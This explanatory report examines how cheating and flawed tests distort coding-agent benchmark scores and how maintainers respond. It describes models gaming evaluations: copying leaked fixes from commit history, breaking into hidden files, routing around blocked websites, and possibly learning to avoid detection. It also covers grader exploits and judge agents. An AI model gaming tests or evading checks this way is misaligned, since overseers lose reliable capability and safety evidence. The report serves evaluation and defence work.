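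Counting cheating runs as failures can also understate the trend. If newer models cheat more, the rule fails them on more tasks they could have solved honestly, which flattens the line. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, GPT-5.6's 11.3 hours is roughly level with the result for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR had added to its series in February. By that figure, the time horizon barely changed between the two models. If the cheating runs count as successes, it rose more than twentyfold. The true change is probably somewhere in between.

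METR's earlier estimate for GPT-5.4 seems to have been less sensitive to how cheating was counted. Smith reports in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* that the estimate was 5.7 hours with cheating counted as failure and 13 hours with it counted as success. The article is marked as AI-generated, so these figures need confirmation. If they are right, the choice of rule changed the result by a factor of 2.3 for GPT-5.4, compared with at least 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

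### A ranking that changes with its parts

An index that averages several benchmarks can move when one of them changes, even if the models stay the same. For example, Artificial Analysis's switch from SWE-Bench Pro to DeepSWE lifted Codex with GPT-5.5 by 11 points, putting it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* shows that DeepSWE replaced the company's own harder selection of SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The index gives its three benchmarks equal weight. If it already did so in June, GPT-5.5's 11-point rise on the index means that it scored about 33 points higher on DeepSWE than on the SWE-Bench Pro tasks. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that the company made the same replacement in its broader Intelligence Index.

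Before the change, three competing systems were almost level. The website Tech Jacks Solutions gives 66 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 65 for GPT-5.5 and 62 for Cursor's Composer 2.5, and describes the figures as reported but unconfirmed. It also reports that Composer's score on the SWE-Bench Pro component had risen from 12% to 47%. Cursor later found that Composer 2.5 lost 20.7 points on the full public benchmark once the leaks were closed. If the score on the component, which uses a harder selection of tasks, was inflated by a similar amount and the earlier score was not inflated, more than half of the 35-point rise came from inflation.

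The new ranking may not be right, because DeepSWE has only 113 tasks and a lead of three index points could depend on which tasks its builders chose. Artificial Analysis has since replaced DeepSWE too, and in August it began scoring shortcut solutions as zero. The index has gone through eight versions since May 2026, so a trend in its scores over those months would mix changes in the models with changes in the measurement.

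### What older scores can still be corrected

SWE-bench Verified has the longest record of the coding benchmarks, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed". In February 2026 Epoch upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits and reran key models. Scores rose significantly, and Epoch's default chart now shows only results from the new version.

This correction raised the scores. Epoch AI's older results had understated what the models could do with better tools and more room to work, so a line joining old and new results would show a jump that no new model caused. The re-scored series also doesn't show how inflated other people's scores are, because Epoch AI blocks the leak in its current runs and hasn't published matching runs with the leak open.

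*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, reports that UTBoost's stricter tests changed the rank of up to 41% of leaderboard entries. It suggests that part of the apparent yearly improvement reflects tighter evaluation and corrected errors. That explanation fits Epoch AI's upgrade but not the correction of leaks and weak tests, which lowers newer models' scores and would make progress look smaller.

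How far anyone can correct an older claim depends on what its developer published or kept:

| What is available | What an auditor can correct | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Submitted patches | False passes due to weak tests | SWE-ABS regraded 11,041 patches from 30 agents |
| Trajectories | The share of passes with a visible shortcut, but not the inflation | Readers found the copying in IQuest-Coder-V1's published runs |
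| The model and the original scaffold | Inflation from leaks, through a sealed re-run | Cursor ran its evaluations again in a stricter harness |
| Only the score | Nothing directly | Many company announcements |

METR's maintainer study was possible because Epoch AI publishes its evaluation data for other researchers to analyse. METR also publishes the raw data behind its time horizons, so others can try a different rule for handling cheating by the earlier models. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake in the whole series without rerunning the models.

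Scores are hard to audit when the runs behind them were not published. A company can retire a model before anyone repeats the evaluation, and a new run in a different scaffold does not show what happened in the original. Leaderboard entries with public patches are also not a random sample of models. If auditors lower those scores but leave company-reported scores alone, the corrected record will mix two standards, and progress will look greatest at the companies that published the least.

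It is even harder to correct old results for solutions that models recalled from training, because the stored patches and trajectories don't show how a model would have done on a bug it had never seen.

### Progress that survives the corrections

Scores still show progress after correction. According to OpenAI, the best score on the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Subtracting 20.7 points, the largest drop Cursor measured on the benchmark, still leaves a gain of about 36 points. If the original 23.3% was also inflated, the true gain would be larger.

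The sealed results on SWE-Bench Pro V2 also show that a model that often uses shortcuts can still be capable. GPT-5.6 Sol had a violation on 71 of the 104 tasks in the Scale AI comparison, yet Dan and colleagues found that it passed 95.5% of their repaired tasks. The repaired instructions and fixes remembered from training may have helped, but a model that relied on copying for most of its passes would probably have scored lower.

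V2 gives little information about the slope of the trend, though. Its results cover 11 systems but not GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.6, so nobody can yet compare the gains on the old and repaired tasks. The best systems also have almost no room left to improve.

The 51-task Hard split still separates the models. Claude Haiku 5.5 trails Opus 5 by 12 points on all 642 tasks and by 45 points on the Hard split (52.9% to 98.0%). Gemini 3.8 Flash beats Claude Sonnet 5 on the full set, 94.9% to 93.2%, but loses on the Hard split, 58.8% to 88.2%. Each Hard task is worth about two points, so small gaps on the split mean little, but Flash and Sonnet are 15 tasks apart.

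Other evidence suggests that benchmark flaws sometimes hid progress. In CAIS's sealed runs, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5.3 points higher than Opus 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, while Anthropic reported a gain of only 1.8 points. CAIS and Anthropic used different scaffolds, so leaks or grading errors may not explain the difference, but sealing the environment did not reduce the gain in this case.

OpenAI observed that the best published score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. That is one point a month, compared with about seven a month on SWE-Bench Pro over a partly overlapping period. The 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified left the leading models little room for legitimate gains. A forecaster who used only that benchmark would have concluded that progress in coding agents was slowing.

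### Scores as evidence about safety

Companies also use capability scores to decide whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI says these scores inform decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which capabilities call for stronger safeguards. It warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent both those capabilities and the case for a model's safety.

A company may add safeguards a model doesn't yet need if its capability score is too high, but may release a dangerous model without enough protection if the score is too low. Counting cheating runs as failures lowers the score, which is cautious on a leaderboard but not in a safety assessment. An agent that breaks into hidden files to find an answer has shown a skill that a security assessment should record.

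METR had no usable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, would not make fully automated AI research possible, and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

That conclusion may well be right, but the evidence for it has some of the same weaknesses. Shortcuts could have affected the other benchmark scores. Insofar as the trend rests on METR's own series, it reflects a rule that understates the capabilities of models that cheat often. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

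METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected the model's misbehaviour and shared the incidents, which suggested the company could also catch more worrying tendencies. But METR said it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Scale AI's auditors later found no violations in GPT-6 Astra's passes on the old SWE-Bench Pro. That alone doesn't show whether Astra avoided copying or hid it. But Astra also passed 96.9% of the V2 tasks with the known leaks closed, so it would have had little need to copy on tasks of this kind.

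## How benchmark maintainers respond

Maintainers who learn that their benchmark counts false passes can patch the flaw and rescore old entries, check new submissions for shortcuts, repair the tasks and release a new version, or retire the benchmark. Maintainers and users of the main coding benchmarks have tried all four since 2025.

### Patching and re-scoring

In September 2025, the SWE-bench team hid later commits from agents, but this fix protects only evaluators who switch to the new containers. After IQuestLab ran its evaluation on outdated containers, a SWE-bench maintainer advised everyone to update both the code and the containers.

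A fix has to reach both the published containers and the code that builds them. Adams and colleagues found that SWE-PolyBench's developers had fixed only the containers, so anyone who builds a fresh set still gets the leak. Epoch AI doesn't depend on either fix because it removes the later history each time it starts a container.

Patching a benchmark also doesn't change the scores already on its leaderboard. The ten news items on SWE-bench's front page, dated March 2024 to May 2026, don't mention the leak, re-scored entries, or corrected scores. A full correction would have been difficult because the team would have needed each submitter's model and scaffold to repeat the runs.

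### Whether a patch holds

Wang and colleagues tested how well patches work by attacking the patched benchmarks again. They gave a coding agent a benchmark, a working exploit and BenchJack's list of flaws, and had it repair the benchmark. They then measured how many tasks the original exploit still passed, and how many BenchJack could pass after auditing the repaired version from scratch.

After one round of patches, the original exploits passed almost no tasks, but fresh attacks by BenchJack did much better. The share of tasks it could pass fell by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro). On the other six, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, it could still pass roughly half the tasks or more.

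Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the benchmarks' original design. If the agent and the grader run in the same environment, a patch that blocks one way of changing the verdict leaves others open. They call such flaws "design choices to be undone", and a small code change can't undo them.

The four more successful benchmarks went through three rounds of attack and repair. By the end, BenchJack could pass fewer than 10% of the tasks on each, and none on WebArena and OSWorld.

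This result is encouraging but narrow. The four benchmarks went through three rounds because the first round had worked on them, so the experiment can't show whether more rounds would help the other six. SWE-Bench Pro also fits the explanation poorly, since BenchJack had listed an isolation failure among that benchmark's major flaws. And 0% means only that BenchJack found no exploit. The coding agent Claude Code both attacked and repaired the benchmarks, so it may have overlooked the same flaws in both roles.

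The results also don't show whether the repaired graders still accept legitimate solutions, since a grader that rejects every submission would also block every exploit. Running each benchmark's reference solutions through the repaired grader would catch the worst cases, but not a grader that has become too strict about unusual solutions.

Wang and colleagues turned their eight classes of flaw into a list of 30 yes-or-no questions for developers who haven't released their benchmark yet. In the last group of questions, they ask developers to attack the benchmark themselves before release, when moving the grader out of the agent's environment doesn't invalidate any scores.

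### Policing submissions

Some Terminal-Bench tasks need network access, so the maintainers check the runs instead of blocking access. Under the policy they announced for the 2.0 leaderboard, submitters must provide a trajectory for every passing run. A judge agent checks each of these runs for shortcuts, and submitters can challenge its findings. The maintainers also promised to publish the judge so that submitters can check their own runs before uploading them.

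Terminal-Bench's maintainers punish cheating by submitters more severely than cheating by agents. If a submitter cheats, the maintainers immediately remove the whole entry and decide case by case whether the organisation may submit again. This makes sense because a shortcut found by the model affects one run, while a change to the scaffold can affect all of them. The maintainers use automatic checks to look for misconfigured submissions and rely on users to report what those checks miss.

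Letting submitters challenge findings corrects only the runs that the judge wrongly failed, because submitters have no incentive to report shortcuts that it missed. The maintainers' announcement gives no error rate for the judge, but HackDetect, a comparable system, missed about a quarter of the copied solutions in its test. Publishing the judge makes the process fairer, but a submitter could also use it to adjust an agent until the judge no longer flags its runs.

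Judges also need clear rules to enforce. When CAISI searched its own logs for cheating, it found that some of its instructions were missing rules and others were too strict. On CVE-Bench, it had forbidden agents to look up "any additional information" about a security hole, although it considered it reasonable for them to download the program's source code, as human researchers often do. The new rule allows the source code but forbids published analyses and exploits. A second new rule requires the agent to use the security hole described in the task, so crashing the server another way no longer counts.

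CAISI found that the clearer rules also reduced false alarms from its model reviewers. It suggests discarding cheating runs by hand if they are rare and building a judge into the scoring if they are common.

Since 18 November 2025, SWE-bench's Verified and Multilingual leaderboards have accepted entries only from academic teams and research institutions, according to SourcePulse's *experiments by SWE-bench*, a third-party summary of the submissions repository. Submitters must have open-source methods and a peer-reviewed publication, and must include their trajectories.

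This makes new entries easier to check, but it excludes most commercial agents, whose scores appear only in company announcements. The SWE-bench team partly makes up for this by running models itself in a simple scaffold called mini-SWE-agent, and the front page marks the runs the team performed or checked. Those results are more trustworthy, but they are weak evidence of how the same models perform in the companies' own scaffolds.

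### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro V2 is the most thorough repair so far. Dan and colleagues worked on the 731 public tasks in three rounds, followed by a final review.

In the first round, the maintainers repaired 40 containers, some of which held leaked test files. In the second round, an automated audit flagged 387 tasks, and engineers revised them in batches and audited them again until about 700 of the 731 tasks passed. They could not get the remaining 30 or so to pass by editing the tasks.

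In the third round, language models audited the task files and, separately, failed runs by strong agents. The audit of task files flagged 161 tasks, which a person reviewed, and the audit of failed runs added 39, for a total of 200.

Twenty-three contracted engineers then spent 404 hours on these flags, or about two hours per flagged task. Each worked in a programming language they use professionally and had to cite the exact file and line that supported their decision. High-priority flags got a second independent review and a third check by the project team. What happened next depended on where the fault lay:

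- If the flag was wrong, the engineers left the task unchanged. This happened with 45 tasks, and in 26 of them the model had claimed that the instruction gave away the solution.
- If the instruction was at fault, they edited it. This applied to 69 tasks, but the team later removed 16 of them before release.
- If the fault was in the tests, the grader or the container, they set the task aside. This removed 73 tasks, which with the other 16 makes the 89 discarded.

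The engineers never changed a hidden test to match an instruction. They reasoned that a weaker test changes what the benchmark measures, and that the person editing it can easily make a task easier without noticing. Instead, the instruction has to state any behaviour that the tests check, but not how the reference patch achieves it. The drawback is that a task with a sound idea and one bad test has to be dropped.

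A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or the reference patch, then checked each repair by writing a solution from the edited instruction alone. The team kept the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is a better check than having a model attempt the task, because a model may remember the published fix and pass even when the instruction is incomplete.

It isn't clear whether every edited instruction got this check. The paper's abstract says they all did, but the description of the final review, in which the team edited another 116 instructions, doesn't mention the check. Many of those edits were short additions, such as an exact value or the order of some items, so the risk is probably small.

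The final review of the whole set also found many faults that the earlier audits had missed. Of the 119 repaired tasks whose tests had required something unstated, 94 came from this review and only 25 from flags that the engineers confirmed. A maintainer who stopped after the flagged tasks would have left most of these faults in place, even with strong models doing the flagging.

Finally, the team confirmed that the reference patch passes and an empty patch fails on all 642 remaining tasks, although a task with weak tests can also pass this check.

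Another team's *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, which Dan and colleagues describe, took less work. It started from faults that users and outside auditors had already reported, refined 102 tasks, and checked the changes by having models attempt them. It blocks a list of websites, whereas V2 blocks everything except the connection to the model. A block list is less disruptive, but agents at Poolside moved on to other sites when GitHub was blocked.

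The best systems solve nearly all of the repaired benchmark, but Dan and colleagues argue that it is still useful for comparing cheaper models and comparing costs. Kimi K3, for example, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, with similar pass rates. They also suggest using V2 to test new versions of an agent product, because a failure on a task that all recent systems solve is worth investigating. These are good uses, but they don't show which leading model is best.

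### Retiring a benchmark

OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026 and told developers to use SWE-Bench Pro instead. In July, after its own audit, it withdrew that recommendation.

The independent audit published a day after the February recommendation had already found lenient tests. OpenAI might not have had to change its advice twice in one year if it had reviewed the successor as closely as it reviewed SWE-bench Verified.

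The second time, OpenAI didn't name a replacement but called for benchmarks that experienced software developers build specifically to test models. It argues that pull requests come out of long discussions between people, so the description, the code and the tests often don't fit together as a self-contained task.

Purpose-built tasks would avoid some of these faults, and their solutions wouldn't already be on the web. But they need auditing too, as the repairs to 22 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks show.

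Retiring a benchmark doesn't correct its old scores or stop people from quoting them. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI published its findings about both benchmarks but not its verdict on each task. With those verdicts, anyone with a model's per-task results could have recalculated its score without the broken tasks. Without them, other researchers have to find the broken tasks again.

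### Sealed tests and realistic work

Blocking network access and hiding the commit history make a score easier to interpret but the work less realistic. Programmers normally read documentation online and look through old commits, and a product that does this well is more useful than one that can't. A score obtained under these restrictions measures what a model can do without that help.

CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline, but it lets agents in its cybersecurity evaluations install software and visit approved websites. It allows this because it has seen agents use the web legitimately to read documentation or look up numbers in FactorDB, a database of factorised numbers that helps with some code-breaking tasks.

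Dan and colleagues block network access only while the agent works. The network is open during setup and grading, so the grader can still run the 32 tasks that have to download something at that stage. The agent can't read any documentation that isn't in the container.

Cursor prefers tasks from private repositories. Because the fixes aren't public, an agent can use the web and its other tools as it would in real work. However, outsiders can't check the tasks or the graders, so readers have to trust the company that sells the product. An independent organisation could hold the private tasks instead, but it would need auditing too.

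### New versions and old scores

Every repair makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. The SWE-Bench Pro team discarded 89 tasks and repaired 391 of the remaining 642. Someone with an older system's per-task results could leave out the discarded and repaired tasks, but even the other 251 have a new grader. Older systems would have to attempt the new version for their scores to be comparable.

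Changes to the scaffold can also make results hard to compare. According to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard page, results from versions 1 and 2 of mini-SWE-agent aren't necessarily comparable, even though the 500 tasks are the same. Version 1 extracted commands from the model's written reply, while in version 2 the model issues them through tool calls.

A version number and a list of changes at least let readers see when scores in a series stop being comparable. Epoch AI keeps a dated list for its own runs and notes whether it expects each change to affect scores. Without these details, a score "on SWE-Bench Pro" could now refer to the original tasks, V2 or SWE-Bench Pro Verified, and even runs on the original tasks can have different network rules.

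Benchmark documentation often omits rules for what agents may do. By reading other evaluators' published trajectories, CAISI discovered that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while they ran it without. The documentation wasn't clear about which set-up to use. CAISI recommends that developers state what agents may access and which rules belong in the instructions.

### An audit trail for every leaderboard

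Maintainers usually audit their own benchmarks. They know the graders best and can repair them, but they also decide what counts as a fault and how prominently to announce it. Outsiders were the first to report the history leaks in SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro. They could find these leaks because the containers or trajectories were public.

Ganhotra proposes a rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would accompany every published score and include:

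- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- the details that the tests require but the instructions leave out, such as function names
- what the maintainers did to prevent leaks
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one

The proposal is aimed at people who buy coding tools as much as researchers. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who reads "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. The director doesn't learn that the model may have seen some of the tasks in training or that the tests check for unstated requirements.

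Ganhotra argues that AI companies know about these problems and put them in footnotes. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it attached a note about memorisation to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score. The proposed trail would put a second score next to the first, so readers could see whether the problem affects the result.

The rule would also cover companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal Expert-SWE benchmark, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but gave no results for other companies' models and didn't explain how it had built or checked the tasks. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the 4.6-point gain reflects better programming.

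A useful audit trail would need to include the agent's trajectories, or at least record who reviewed them and what they found, because information about the tasks alone wouldn't be enough to catch an agent that copies. IQuest-Coder-V1's copying was found in its trajectories.

Publishing more is also risky, because solutions and detailed write-ups can end up in the training data of later models, or an agent can find them during a run. CAISI suggests that developers share solutions only on request or protect them from automatic collection. If a company can't publish its trajectories, CAISI recommends releasing a representative sample of tasks, or describing the set-up and how reviewers looked for cheating. A sample lets outsiders check some of the work while the other tasks stay private, but it can miss a shortcut that appears in only a few runs.
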